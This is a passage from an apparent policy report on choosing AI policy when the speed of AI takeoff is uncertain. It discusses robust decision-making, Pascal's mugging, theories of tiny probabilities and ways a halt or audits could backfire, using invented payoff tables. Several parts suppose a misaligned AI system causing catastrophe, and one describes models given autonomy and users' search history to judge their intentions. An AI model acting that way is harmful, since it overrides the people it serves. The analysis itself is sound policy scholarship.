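Other RAND work uses less of the method. Mazarr and Agachi (2025), in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, compare six typical strategies and recommend several "no-regret" steps. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* has a formal model, but it uses game theory to work out how the United States and China would behave if each pursued its own interests. In the simplest version, both countries would grow fastest if they cooperated, but each has an incentive to sabotage the other. A government could use that finding in a robust decision-making model, because it suggests one way a restriction might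 backfire.

Some of the work described earlier in this report is closer in technique to robust decision-making. Jones's simulations of spending on AI safety could also be used to find the conditions under which a fixed budget, such as 5% of GDP, would do badly. Gan's minimum for the productivity of safety research is already the kind of failure condition that robust decision-making is meant to find.

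### Do probabilities come back in?

In *Tough Enough?* (2022), the philosophers Andreas Mogensen and David Thorstad ask whether robust satisficing is a sound rule for long-term policy. One of their worries is that it may seem plausible only because people tacitly rely on probabilities. A policy that does well in most futures sounds attractive, perhaps only because people assume that one of those futures will probably come true.

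The two-column table shows how this can happen. Suppose analysts treat every value of *p* from 0.01% to 12% as a separate future, and prefer the policy with the highest expected value in most of them. If they test values at equal intervals, such as 1%, 2% and 3%, the hedge wins in about 87% of cases. If they test values at equal ratios, such as 0.01%, 0.1% and 1%, resilience-first wins in about 71%. Both procedures seem neutral and use the same evidence about AI, but the analysts in effect decide how much weight to give small probabilities when they choose how to space the futures.

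Defenders of the method can reply that counting is only a first step, and that decision-makers should also look at how much each policy loses. When *p* is close to zero, the hedge scores at most 10 points lower than resilience-first. When *p* is 12%, resilience-first scores 69 points lower than the hedge. These figures do not depend on the spacing. But to decide whether to risk losing 10 points to avoid losing 69, a government still needs some idea of which case is more likely, or a rule such as minimax regret that does not use likelihoods.

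The limits set on each uncertain input also affect the results. Helgeson notes that experts usually choose the highest and lowest values, and that inputs with wider ranges are more likely to appear important. If sceptics exclude every future in which AI speeds up its own development, no policy in the analysis will fail because of a fast takeoff. If people worried about a fast takeoff include one that lasts a single day, nearly every policy will fail.

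Analysts can also influence the result by choosing which policy to examine first. The futures named "Soft Landing" and "Rapid Growth" describe how one water plan fails, and may be a poor guide to the weaknesses of the other 23. Similarly, analysts who started from open release would classify futures by whether openness led to disaster, while those who started from a halt would classify them by whether the halt backfired. Analysts usually address this by repeating the analysis with a different starting policy each time. Helgeson points out that this conflicts with a common assumption in decision theory, that people should settle on one description of a problem before they choose. Several descriptions may be an advantage in a dispute as polarised as the one over takeoff, because each camp can see how its opponents' policy could fail as well as its own.

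Mogensen and Thorstad's other worry is that satisficing treats all acceptable policies as equally good, even when one is better than another. If a policy with regrets of 5, 20 and 30 were added to the table, both it and the hedge would meet the standard of 100, but no sensible government would be indifferent between them. Mogensen and Thorstad look partly to voting theory for a justification of satisficing. One way to develop the analogy is to treat each future as a voter that approves every policy meeting the standard in that future. The policy with the most approvals wins. This explains why meeting a standard might matter, but the result still depends on which futures the analysts have chosen to include.

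A government can avoid most of this problem by using the standard only to eliminate policies. It would reject those that fail badly in plausible futures, then choose among the rest by another rule. Robust decision-making would then be a step before the other rules rather than an alternative to them.

### Simulating a takeoff that nobody understands

Robust decision-making needs a model, and nobody has a trusted model of takeoff. Robalino and Lempert could discard any simulated future that contradicted half a century of economic history, yet emissions in the remaining futures still differed by a factor of ten. There has been no past takeoff to test AI models against, so their results would probably vary far more, and might reflect what the modellers imagined more than how AI would develop.

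Lempert would answer that the method is designed for models that nobody can validate. Analysts use them to learn what follows from different assumptions, and they can include models that contradict each other. One model could follow the AI Futures Project and let automated research speed up further research, while another could follow Narayanan and Kapoor and make progress depend on slow real-world tests. A policy that did well in both would be hard for either camp to dismiss. But the analysts would still have to estimate how much audits or a halt reduce the danger in each model, and on the table's figures those estimates matter more than the exact probability of a fast takeoff.

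Some possibilities may be missing from every model. Nordström (2021), in *AI under great uncertainty*, argues that when governments decide whether and how to use AI in public decision-making, they cannot identify all the options or consequences, and may not even know what the problem includes. The same is surely true of decisions about takeoff. Testing a policy against a thousand futures gives no protection from a danger that all of them leave out, as the Channel Tunnel forecasts left out low-cost airlines.

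Adaptive policies are the best available response to surprises, since a government that monitors events can react to ones it did not predict. They work much better in a slow takeoff than in a fast one. Schiphol's managers could take months to raise landing fees after emissions passed the limit. In a takeoff that lasts a year, a government might have only weeks, so before the takeoff begins it would need to choose the warning sign and decide who has the authority to respond.

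## Is the argument a Pascal's mugging?

Anyone who tests policies against extreme futures has to decide which ones deserve any weight. A disastrous takeoff may be improbable, but the loss would be so large that it can still dominate the calculation. Critics compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager or to Pascal's mugging. The two arguments have different flaws, and a case for preparing for fast takeoff could have one flaw without the other.

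### The wager and the mugging

The mathematician Blaise Pascal argued in his *Pensées* (1670) that belief in God is a good bet. If God exists, believers gain eternal happiness and unbelievers suffer forever; if not, believers lose only some finite pleasures. An infinite gain multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so people should try to believe, however unlikely God's existence seems.

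The argument fails because an infinite reward makes the size of the probability irrelevant. There might be a god who rewards only atheists, and betting on that god has infinite expected value too. Rendall (2017), in *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk*, reports another objection from the philosopher Alan Hájek. Someone who ignores the wager and goes out for a hamburger still has some chance of ending up a believer, and that chance multiplied by infinity is also infinite. Every action therefore has the same expected value, so the wager gives no reason to choose one over another.

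*Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager* (Leben, 2020) applies Pascal's wager to AI. If the destruction of humanity is an infinite loss, any plausible chance that AI causes it outweighs all of AI's finite benefits. But humanity might also die out because it lacked a superintelligent AI to save it from some other threat. Leben concludes that the two infinite losses cancel, which leaves only the ordinary benefits of AI, so people should build it. If the losses were finite, the two dangers would cancel only if they were equally likely, so a government would have to compare their probabilities.

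Pascal's mugging does without infinity. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced it in a 2007 blog post, *Pascal's Mugging*. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside our universe to kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are a compact notation for huge numbers:

- 3↑3 is 3 × 3 × 3, or 27.
- 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion.
- 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of powers, 3 to the 3 to the 3 and so on, about 7.6 trillion layers high.

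The number in the threat has one more arrow and is incomparably larger.

Yudkowsky argued that even if the stranger is almost certainly lying, that may not be enough reason to dismiss the threat. On a standard formal version of Occam's razor, each extra binary digit in a hypothesis's description halves its probability. But a very short description can name an enormous number, so the threatened harm can grow much faster than the probability falls. Yudkowsky was worried about an AI that followed such a formula strictly and could not dismiss the mugger as a person would. He had no solution that satisfied him.

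*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009) presents the problem as a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return ten times its contents the next day. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will keep his promise at 1 in 1,000, so the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times. Pascal still refuses, because he thinks the man is much less likely to deliver 20,000 livres than 100.

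That is a good answer, so the mugger asks for a probability before he offers a payoff. He claims to have magic powers that can produce any finite amount of happiness, and asks how likely it is that he has them and will keep *any* promise he makes, however generous. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days, which are worth 100 days in expectation. Pascal hands over the wallet. If he had named a smaller probability, the mugger would have offered more.

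A case is a mugging if it has these features:

- The probability is tiny, far below anything people have practice in estimating.
- The stakes grow faster than the probability shrinks, so a sceptic who lowers the probability does not change the conclusion.
- No evidence singles out this threat. An unseen "anti-mugger" might just as well reward Pascal for keeping his wallet.

A reader of Yudkowsky's post asked why refusing to pay would make the deaths more likely rather than less likely. Another answered that people keep their word somewhat more often than chance. When the stakes are this large, that slight difference is enough to justify paying for someone who maximises expected value.

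### Narayanan and Kapoor's charge

Narayanan and Kapoor make the comparison with Pascal's wager in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They write that some people give extinction an unfathomably large negative value because it would prevent all the human lives, physical or simulated, that might come later. On that view, reducing the risk should always be everyone's top priority, however small the risk is. Narayanan and Kapoor think that policymakers are rightly wary of this reasoning but that it has a strong hold on people who work on AI safety.

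They then leave future generations aside. An AI catastrophe could kill billions of people who are alive today, so with a world population of about eight billion, even a 1% risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths. They argue that anyone who took that figure seriously would have to raise spending on AI risk by orders of magnitude and consider draconian measures such as stopping AI development. They think it would be very unwise to do this based on estimates that have no method behind them.

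These are separate complaints, and only the first describes a mugging. The second case is an ordinary expected-value calculation whose conclusion depends on the probability. If the risk is 0.01% instead of 1%, the expected toll falls from 80 million to 800,000, and the case for expensive measures becomes much weaker. Narayanan and Kapoor are really objecting to the 1% estimate. The 2015 blog post *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* criticized the use of "Pascal's mugging" for any argument that combined a low probability with huge stakes.

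Narayanan and Kapoor make a stronger case that people handle such numbers badly. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the probability of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that 15% is about a thousand times higher than any figure they would call optimistic. A literal 15% risk of extinction means 1.2 billion expected deaths.

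### Does AI takeoff have the features of a mugging?

Published estimates of the danger mostly run from a fraction of 1% to 50%, far above one in 10 quadrillion. In *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, the blogger Ozy Brennan reports asking people who work in AI safety how likely humanity is to go extinct within a decade. They gave figures such as 10%, 20% or 50%, and sometimes 99%. Nobody gave a chance like one in a sextillion and then argued that it mattered because septillions of future people were at stake. Brennan's own guess is perhaps 1%, which Brennan points out is an ordinary number, about the share of Americans who are in prison or jail at any given time.

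Gregory Lewis goes further in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* (2022), arguing that societies routinely and sensibly manage risks of about one in a million, so nobody should call a risk of that size or larger a mugging. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and engine failures cause fatal crashes on fewer than one flight in a million. Engineers still design airliners that can fly and land on one engine, and pilots rehearse a failure just after take-off. Astronomers search for asteroids large enough to devastate the planet, although Lewis puts the chance of such an impact between one in a million and one in 10 million per century.

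These examples show that people need not ignore a one-in-a-million risk, but they don't show how much people should give up to reduce it. Rehearsing an engine failure requires a much smaller sacrifice than grounding every plane. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* similarly argues that wearing seat belts and helmets is reasonable, but that this does not imply people should make arbitrary sacrifices for a one-in-a-million chance of a very large payoff.

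The risks in Lewis's examples are also well measured, unlike the risk from AI. One commenter on his essay suggested that a probability is Pascalian only if it is both tiny and poorly grounded. On this view, a one-in-a-trillion chance of averting an impact could be worth acting on if it came from good astronomical data. Lewis replied that he would rather lower the estimate to reflect the weak evidence, perhaps by orders of magnitude, and then treat the result like any other probability. That seems right for governments, because they have to say how large the discount is. But for AI it brings back Narayanan and Kapoor's worry that a forecaster could enormously overstate a small risk without anyone noticing.

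Another commenter described a warning sign. Someone claims that a disaster is 1% likely, then lowers the estimate to 0.1% after a minute of argument and to 0.01% after another minute, and the critic still has five more arguments. The person making the claim can still say that the expected loss is large, but should ask where the estimate would settle after a longer discussion. Estimates of AI risk did not collapse in this way during the 2022 forecasting tournament, which is some evidence that they are stable, though stubbornness on both sides would produce the same result.

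Whether the stakes can grow faster than the probability shrinks depends on whose lives people count. If they count only people alive today, the loss is at most about eight billion deaths, and the argument fails once the probability is low enough. Jones's basic model of safety spending counts only these people, and its optimal spending is zero when the risk is small. If people count everyone who might ever live, the loss has no obvious limit, and they can answer any doubt about the probability by imagining a larger future. In the philosopher Balfour's paper *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub uses this reasoning to get a free pint from a descendant of Pascal. His argument relies on plausible beliefs about humanity's long-term future and the minuscule chance that an everyday action could change it, rather than on magic powers.

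The invented table passes this test as it stands. If *p*, the probability that takeoff is fast, falls below 1.5%, the hedge is no longer worthwhile. To keep the hedge ahead at a *p* of one in a million, its defenders would have to change resilience-first's payoff in a fast takeoff from −1000 to about −10 million. Someone who increases the loss whenever a critic lowers the probability is doing what Bostrom's mugger did.

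The evidence for a fast takeoff is disputed, but there is much more of it than in a Pascal's mugging, where the only evidence is the mugger's word. Researchers can look for signs that AI is speeding up its own development. Brennan adds that some AI developers say their work might kill everyone, whereas people who develop malaria vaccines or electric aircraft do not say this about theirs. However, Narayanan and Kapoor's point about who becomes an AI researcher applies here too.

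Evidence for the threat doesn't by itself show which response would help. A commenter on Lewis's essay proposed treating an argument as a mugging, and ignoring it, if the same reasoning supports an action and its opposite equally well. For example, if AGI had only a one-in-a-trillion chance of arriving in the next two centuries, safety research today might easily do as much harm as good, because nobody would know what such a system would look like. The inability to act on the risk would then matter more than its low probability.

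### The chance that a policy makes the difference

A reader who works in AI safety put a better version of the charge in a comment on Brennan's essay. The risk of catastrophe may not be tiny, but the amount by which a typical person can change it may be. Governments should ask the same question about their policies. The number to multiply by the stakes is

Δ = (probability of catastrophe without the policy) − (probability of catastrophe with it).

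This can be far smaller than the probability of catastrophe itself, as an example with invented numbers shows:

| Step | Assumed chance | Chance of all steps so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophe happens if the government does nothing | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| The policy covers the developer who would cause it | 1 in 4 | 1 in 400 |
| The policy then prevents it | 1 in 5 | 1 in 2,000 |
| One official's work decides whether the policy functions | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2 million |

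For the government as a whole, Δ is 1 in 2,000, so the policy saves an expected four million of the eight billion people alive today. For the official, Δ is 1 in 2 million, or 4,000 expected lives. Both probabilities are far larger than the one Pascal gave the mugger, but the official's is below Lewis's one in a million. A government with few AI developers on its territory would have a smaller Δ than the one in the example. If its policy had only a 1 in 400 chance of covering the right developer, its Δ would be 1 in 200,000.

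The example assumes the policy can only help. If it also had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe that would not otherwise have happened, Δ would fall from 0.05% to 0.04%, and the expected benefit from 4 million lives to 3.2 million. If the chance of backfire were higher than 1 in 2,000, the policy would be expected to cause more deaths than it prevented. Assuming that more lives are at stake would not change this, because it would multiply the harm as well as the benefit. An advocate who appeals to trillions of future people therefore has to show that the policy makes catastrophe less likely.

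Each assumed chance could also be badly wrong. One commenter on Lewis's essay was more worried by this than by small probabilities, because an estimate of his own effect on AI risk might depend on five factors, each uncertain by a factor of ten. If the first three chances in the example were all ten times smaller, Δ for the whole government would be 1 in 2 million. The policy might still be worth adopting, but only if it were much cheaper. If the US government counts only the roughly 340 million US residents and values each life at $10 million, it should pay up to about $1.7 trillion for the policy when Δ is 1 in 2,000, but only about $1.7 billion when Δ is 1 in 2 million.

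The table of policies partly hides this problem because it assumes the hedge is certain to limit the loss to −350 in a fast takeoff. If the hedge had only a one in ten chance of working, and the loss was otherwise −1000, its average payoff in a fast takeoff would be −935, and it would beat resilience-first only if *p* were above about 13%. With a one in a hundred chance, *p* would have to be above about 61%. Advocates of the hedge therefore need evidence that audits and reserve powers work, rather than just a high estimate of *p*.

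The official's tiny share is less of a problem than it looks. Suppose 1,000 officials each have the same 1 in 2 million chance of making the difference, and each decides that it is too small to act on. The government then loses a policy worth four million expected lives. Lewis roughly estimates that crossing a British road without looking carries a risk of serious injury of about 8 in a million. A person could dismiss that risk at each crossing, but at one crossing a day for 80 years it adds up to about one in five. Voters are in a similar position, since a single vote almost never decides a large election.

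It therefore makes more sense to judge the joint effort first and then ask who should contribute. This helps the official only if the joint effort works, because even a thousand auditors have no effect if audits do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

### What every theory of tiny probabilities gives up

Some probabilities really are tiny, and every way philosophers have found to deal with them has unwelcome implications. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show why with a story. A dying person has a ticket that guarantees one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives 10 years with a probability of 0.999. The next ticket gives 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the reward by ten and lowers its probability by only 0.1%, so each seems well worth making. After 50,000 swaps,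 the person has a less than 1 in 10²¹ chance of getting 10^50,000 years, and dies that night.

Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory must do one of the following:

- Be reckless, which means giving up any sure benefit for an arbitrarily small chance of a big enough one.
- Be timid, which means sometimes refusing to accept a tiny reduction in probability in exchange for any increase in the reward, however vast.
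- Allow A to be better than B, and B than C, without A being better than C.

They say little about the last option, which would let someone accept every swap as an improvement and still deny that the final ticket is better than the first. But a government that reasoned this way might prefer the hedge to resilience-first, the halt to the hedge, and resilience-first to the halt. It would then have no policy it could settle on.

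One way to be timid is to treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. Bradley Monton defends this in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), arguing that people who maximise expected utility can be needlessly likely to end up "poor and on death's door". The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested the same thing in 1714.

In *In defence of fanaticism*, Wilkinson describes and rejects a different argument, from the philosopher Nick Smith. Smith argues that a usable rule must allow some margin of error, because nobody can work out exact probabilities for every outcome. Since people may ignore outcomes with a probability of zero, he says, they may also ignore outcomes whose probability is within some small margin, ε, of zero. Wilkinson replies that the rule "ignore anything below ε" needs a margin of error too, which would allow people to ignore anything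 below 2ε, then 3ε, and eventually everything.

A threshold also gives different answers depending on how finely people divide up the outcomes. A 1% chance of AI catastrophe might consist of 100,000 detailed scenarios, each with a probability of one in 10 million. A government that ignored everything below one in a million would ignore every scenario, and so the whole risk. Beckstead and Thomas suggest ranking the outcomes from worst to best and ignoring the extremes at either end, except to break ties, only if their combined probability is below the threshold. The 1% risk then counts however people describe it. But a risk just above the threshold still gets its full weight while one just below it gets almost none, and no forecaster can estimate AI risk precisely enough to say which side it is on.

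Monton also argues that maximising expected value works well only over many decisions, and that people have one short life. Wilkinson grants this argument some weight for personal choices. He replies that many people make many moral choices, so the long shots that succeed will make up for those that fail. This reply does not work well for AI catastrophe, because averaging needs many separate gambles. A catastrophe that killed everyone would be a single loss for the whole world and leave nobody to make the next decision.

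Another way to be timid is to put a limit on how good or bad an outcome can be. The devil's offers then stop being attractive, because a person who already expects a million happy years has little more to gain. Beckstead and Thomas illustrate the problem with this approach using a lottery that has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. Suppose the lottery is changed so that, when it pays out, it saves 10,000 lives 99% of the time and 999 lives the rest of the time. That is surely better. After 1,000 such changes, each multiplying the larger number by ten and subtracting one from the smaller, the lottery has a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1003 lives and otherwise saves nobody. A theory with a limit on value can imply that this is no better than the original lottery, although every change seemed to be an improvement.

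A limit also makes today's choices depend on remote events. If many good lives elsewhere have already brought the world close to the limit, saving people here adds little. Beckstead and Thomas use the example of flourishing lives in distant galaxies, and Wilkinson uses the example of people in ancient Egypt. Wilkinson's *Egyptology and Fanaticism* defends this argument against its critics.

For catastrophes, the limit would have to apply to how bad things can get. Beckstead and Thomas find this especially hard to believe, because extra years of suffering do not seem to matter less as they accumulate. The limit would have to be very low to undermine an argument based on people alive today. A government would have to think, for example, that eight billion deaths are hardly worse than eight million.

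Wilkinson chooses recklessness, which he calls fanaticism. In his main example, someone has $2,000 to give away. One charity would spend it on bednets and certainly save a life. The other charity researches how to run minds on positronium, an exotic form of matter, and has perhaps a 1 in 10^100 chance of creating infinitely many blissful lives. Wilkinson argues that the second gift may be better, and that the same is true if the number of lives is finite but large enough.

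Wilkinson knows how absurd this sounds, but does not trust people's intuitions about small probabilities. In one study, jurors were as ready to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as with a 1 in a million chance. In another, many people treated an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm as no worse than one with no risk. He also thinks the alternatives are worse. Suppose a theory avoids fanaticism and always ranks two gambles the same way when all their payoffs are multiplied by the same number. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper, the theory must sometimes prefer a minuscule benefit to an astronomically large one because the minuscule one is very slightly more likely.

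Bad intuitions are a reason to be humble about the mugging, but they don't show that Pascal should pay the mugger. Recklessness also has problems. Beckstead and Thomas argue that a reckless theory ranks any chance of an infinite reward above any guaranteed finite reward, which brings back Pascal's original wager.

This dispute changes little for the government in the example, whose Δ is 1 in 2,000. It can act without being reckless on a probability of that size, which is far above any threshold that people usually propose, and the people whose lives are at stake already exist. The dispute matters much more to someone who argues that a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of improving the far future should come before everything else.

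### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Economists have had a similar dispute about climate change. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), Martin Weitzman drew on 22 scientific studies to warn of a small but significant chance that the world would warm by 10°C or even 20°C. According to his "dismal theorem", such extreme possibilities can dominate a cost-benefit analysis even when they are very unlikely.

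The theorem depends on how quickly the probability falls as outcomes get worse. Suppose each further step of damage is half as likely as the one before it but three times as bad. Each step then adds 1.5 times as much to the expected loss as the last, and the total grows without limit. If each step were only 1.5 times as bad, it would add three-quarters as much as the last, and the total would be finite. A distribution has a "fat tail" when the probability of extreme outcomes falls slowly. In both the theorem and the mugging, the stakes grow faster than the probability shrinks, but Weitzman's warning came from published science, not a stranger's threat.

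William Nordhaus, another climate economist, thought Weitzman had exaggerated. As Rendall summarises his reply, a catastrophe would require three improbable conditions to hold together. The climate would have to be extremely sensitive to greenhouse gases, the damage from warming would have to be extremely high, and governments and scientists would have to remain complacent as the danger signs appeared. Nordhaus also argued that the theorem leads to unreasonable conclusions. Bailey, in *How Much Should We Pay to Avoid the Tiny Risk of Total Destruction?*, reports his calculation that it implies the world should pay $10 trillion to remove a one-in-100-billion chance of an asteroid strike. That price would make sense only if preventing a strike that was certain to happen were worth about ten billion years of today's world output.

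Weitzman answered with an example about fire insurance. One adviser tells a homeowner that she doesn't need full cover, another tells her that she does, and both seem equally credible. She should not toss a coin, because wrongly going without full cover could cost her far more than wrongly buying it.

In a similar example from Rendall, a homeowner can buy full cover for $200 a year, and it is worth $500,000 if the house burns down. The first adviser puts the chance of a fire at 1 in 10,000 a year and the second at 1 in 1,000. If she thinks the first is 60% likely to be right, the cover is worth $230 a year, so she should buy it even though she probably doesn't need it. She should buy it as long as the second adviser is more than one-third likely to be right.

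The concerned group in the Forecasting Research Institute's study put the risk of existential catastrophe from AI at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. A government that finds them equally credible should use about 10%, which would affect policy much more like the concerned group's figure than the sceptics'. The concerned group's influence depends on its credibility, so this method doesn't simply reward the loudest alarm, as sceptics may feel it does. If the government gave the concerned group only a 1% chance of being right, its estimate would fall to about 0.3%. Pascal's mugger deserves almost no credence, and he can make up for that only because there is no limit to what he can promise.

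Rendall recognises that Weitzman's reasoning is Pascalian but defends it because the loss from a ruined planet would be finite. If the loss were infinite, people could argue equally well for cutting emissions and for burning more fuel, since either might conceivably cause ruin. Because the loss is finite, it matters that burning more fuel is much more likely to cause ruin, and that scientists understand the mechanism. Rendall also thinks people can reasonably act on smaller risks. He cites the physicist Arthur Compton, who took seriously a chance of about three in a million that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere.

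AI meets Rendall's standard less clearly than climate change does. Physicists agree that greenhouse gases warm the planet, while AI researchers still disagree about whether automated research would lead to a rapid takeoff. A version of Nordhaus's objection also applies to AI, since a catastrophe might require a fast takeoff, a dangerous system and a failure by governments to respond to warnings in time. But multiplying three small probabilities as if they were independent would understate the risk, because a fast takeoff would make that failure more likely. Governments have had decades to notice that the planet is warming, but in a takeoff that lasted a year, they could take every warning seriously and still respond too late.

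## Could the argument justify any restriction?

Most estimates of the danger from AI are far above the tiny probabilities in a Pascal's mugging, but the asymmetric-cost argument could still prove too much. If the loss is large enough, the argument might justify a permanent halt, a ban on computer science degrees, or anything else that could conceivably help.

To state the worry exactly, suppose a restriction costs *c* if takeoff is slow. If takeoff is fast, society loses *L* without the restriction, and the restriction cuts that loss by a share *d*. With *p* as the probability of a fast takeoff, expected value favours the restriction when

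*p* × *d* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *c*

As long as *p* and *d* are above zero, a large enough *L* justifies any *c*. For example, if *p* is 1% and the restriction removes only 1% of the loss, the government should adopt it whenever *L* is more than 9,900 times *c*. Anyone who thinks extinction would be a million times worse than losing the benefits of AI would have to support the restriction in this example.

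The same thing happens in the table if someone argues that −1000 greatly understates human extinction, raises the loss to one billion, and scales the other fast-takeoff payoffs to match. In a fast takeoff, the hedge then scores −350 million and the halt −300 million, while the slow-takeoff payoffs stay the same. Choosing the halt over the hedge loses 70 points in a slow takeoff and gains 50 million in a fast one, so the halt wins once *p* passes 70/(70 + 50,000,000), or about 1 in 700,000. The threshold has fallen from 58% without any new evidence about AI or halts.

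Minimax regret doesn't help, because it also switches to the halt. The hedge's largest regret is now 50,000,000, and the halt's is still 80.

A government could cap *L* by counting only people alive today, or adopt a theory that gives tiny probabilities less weight. But the argument is incomplete even if *L* has no upper limit.

### High stakes do not make a policy work

The argument has a gap because it assumes that *d* is positive. If a restriction might backfire, *d* is an average of good and bad effects and can be negative.

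Let *q* be the chance that a fast takeoff, if it happens, is of the kind where restriction backfires. With the table's original payoffs, the average results in a fast takeoff are:

- Resilience-first: −1000(1 − *q*) − 500*q* = −1000 + 500*q*
- Hedged: −350(1 − *q*) − 600*q* = −350 − 250*q*
- Strict restriction: −300(1 − *q*) − 1200*q* = −300 − 900*q*

The halt does better than the hedge in a fast takeoff when −300 − 900*q* > −350 − 250*q*, which simplifies to 50 > 650*q*, so *q* has to be below 1/13, or about 7.7%. The hedge does better than resilience-first when 650 > 750*q*, so *q* has to be below 13/15, or about 87%.

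Now multiply every payoff for a fast takeoff by some number *k*. Taking the slow takeoff into account as well, the halt beats the hedge when

*p* × *k* × (50 − 650*q*) > (1 − *p*) × 70

If *q* is above 7.7%, the bracket is negative, so no value of *k* can make the halt the better option. A larger *k* only increases its disadvantage.

| Chance of backfire (*q*) | Halt beats hedge if *p* is above (original payoffs) | Halt beats hedge if *p* is above (*L* = one billion) |
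| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 58% | 1 in 700,000 |
| 5% | 80% | 1 in 250,000 |
| 10% | never | never |

The 7.7% threshold comes from invented payoffs. If the halt scored −700 in the backfire column instead of −1200, the threshold would be 33%. In general, if a restriction removes a share *a* of the loss *L* when it works and adds a share *b* when it backfires, it helps in a fast takeoff only if *q* is below *a*/(*a* + *b*). This threshold does not depend on *L*, so higher stakes make a policy's effect more important but do not determine whether the effect is good or bad.

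This result is awkward for people who want a halt because the stakes are huge. With *L* at one billion and *p* at 1%, the halt scores about 45,000 points more than the hedge if *q* is 7% and about 20,000 points less if *q* is 8%. At these stakes, the halt's losses in a slow takeoff hardly matter, and the decision depends entirely on a difference in *q* that nobody can measure.

The result is much kinder to the hedge, which helps unless backfire is very likely.

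### How restrictions might backfire

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor say that the effects of AI policies are uncertain in direction as well as size. They argue that nonproliferation makes catastrophe more likely in the long run, partly because it creates single points of failure. It would also leave only researchers at a few companies with the deep access to advanced models that safety research needs.

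They also make a less familiar argument, that nonproliferation is a mindset that affects how developers design their products. Developers with this mindset keep control of AI as centralized as possible. They might let a model decide which requests are safe instead of trusting the businesses that use it. They might then give the model access to a user's search history so that it can judge the user's intentions. These steps give AI systems more autonomy and more access to data, which would make a misaligned system more dangerous.

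That is a good reason for care in how models enforce safety rules, but it has little bearing on a halt, which gives models no new powers. The harm from leaks is also limited, because if someone steals and publishes the weights of a restricted model, the world ends up roughly where an open release would have put it, only later. The additional harm comes from having neglected other defences while the restriction seemed to work, and a government can avoid this by funding both. The AI Futures Project's reply, that a few companies are easier to govern than thousands of users, also still holds. Narayanan and Kapoor show that *q* is above zero for licences and bans, but they don't show how large it is.

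Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety: A Climb To Armageddon?*, make a stranger argument, which they present as a puzzle. A rock climber is certain to fall. When she is four feet off the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher, but it would not stop her from falling eventually, so it would be kinder to refuse and let her break a few bones now. The version for AI has four premises:

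- A serious safety failure will happen at some point. (They suggest one that kills at least 10,000 people.)
- The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result.
- Safety measures postpone the first failure until AI is more powerful.
- People should not do things that they expect to make matters worse.

It follows that people should not make AI safer.

This argument is a stronger objection to the hedge than to the halt. Audits that catch small faults might reassure everyone and let companies keep building until the first failure is a catastrophe. A halt would stop the building, which is more like telling the climber to stay where she is. A commenter on the forum LessWrong complained that *AI Safety* overlooks pausing, which the commenter considers the main safety measure people are arguing for. But the paper mentions bans on some kinds of AI research and restrictions on hardware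 as possible consequences of its argument.

The argument depends mostly on the premise that failure is certain. Suppose the harm from a failure doubles every year. Without a safety measure, AI fails after three years and does 8 units of harm; with the measure, it fails after six years and does 64. If failure is certain, the measure therefore makes the harm eight times greater. If the measure also has a chance of preventing failure altogether, it reduces expected harm when that chance is above 87.5%.

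Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety measures can become that good. Every measure depends on fallible people, such as programmers and regulators. Safety also requires precision, whereas almost any careless use of great power does damage. And even if safety kept pace with danger on average, one temporary lapse could be enough to cause a serious failure. These are good reasons to expect an eventual failure if AI keeps getting more powerful indefinitely, but they are weaker if developers stop at some level, as a government with emergency powers might require. They also concede in a footnote that, if there is a limit to how much damage a failure can do, the argument applies only until AI is powerful enough to reach that limit. After that, more powerful AI makes a failure no worse, and safety measures at least delay it.

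Another objection is that later failures matter as well as the first. In the paper's own example, a terrorist plans to attack a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and only the village can be saved. Saving it makes the first successful attack much bigger but reduces total deaths. Cappelen and colleagues accept this, but reply that with AI nobody can be sure the later disasters will happen, and that an early disaster might make people more careful.

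They also consider the objection that people learn from failures. They answer that if safety measures make one climb worse, they make every later climb worse too. But this treats the climbs as separate, whereas the objection is that what people learn on one climb changes the next.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Several go beyond secrecy and concentration of power:

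- Chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause. When it ends, developers can suddenly build much more powerful systems, and society has had no practice with the intermediate ones.
- The authorities need so much surveillance to enforce the pause that the state becomes more totalitarian.
- Activism turns violent, or opinion becomes so polarised that legislatures can no longer pass sensible safety rules.

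Bostrom assigns no probabilities to these risks, and he says a failed campaign could also do good, for example by raising funding for safety research. But he explains how the risks depend on who pauses. A leading company that uses its lead for extra precautions creates few of these risks, because its pause ends when a competitor catches up. A national moratorium could push the work into the military. A well-enforced international ban could avoid that, but it would be much more likely to become permanent, because development could not continue anywhere. A government should therefore estimate *q* separately for each kind of halt.

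### Munthe's black hole

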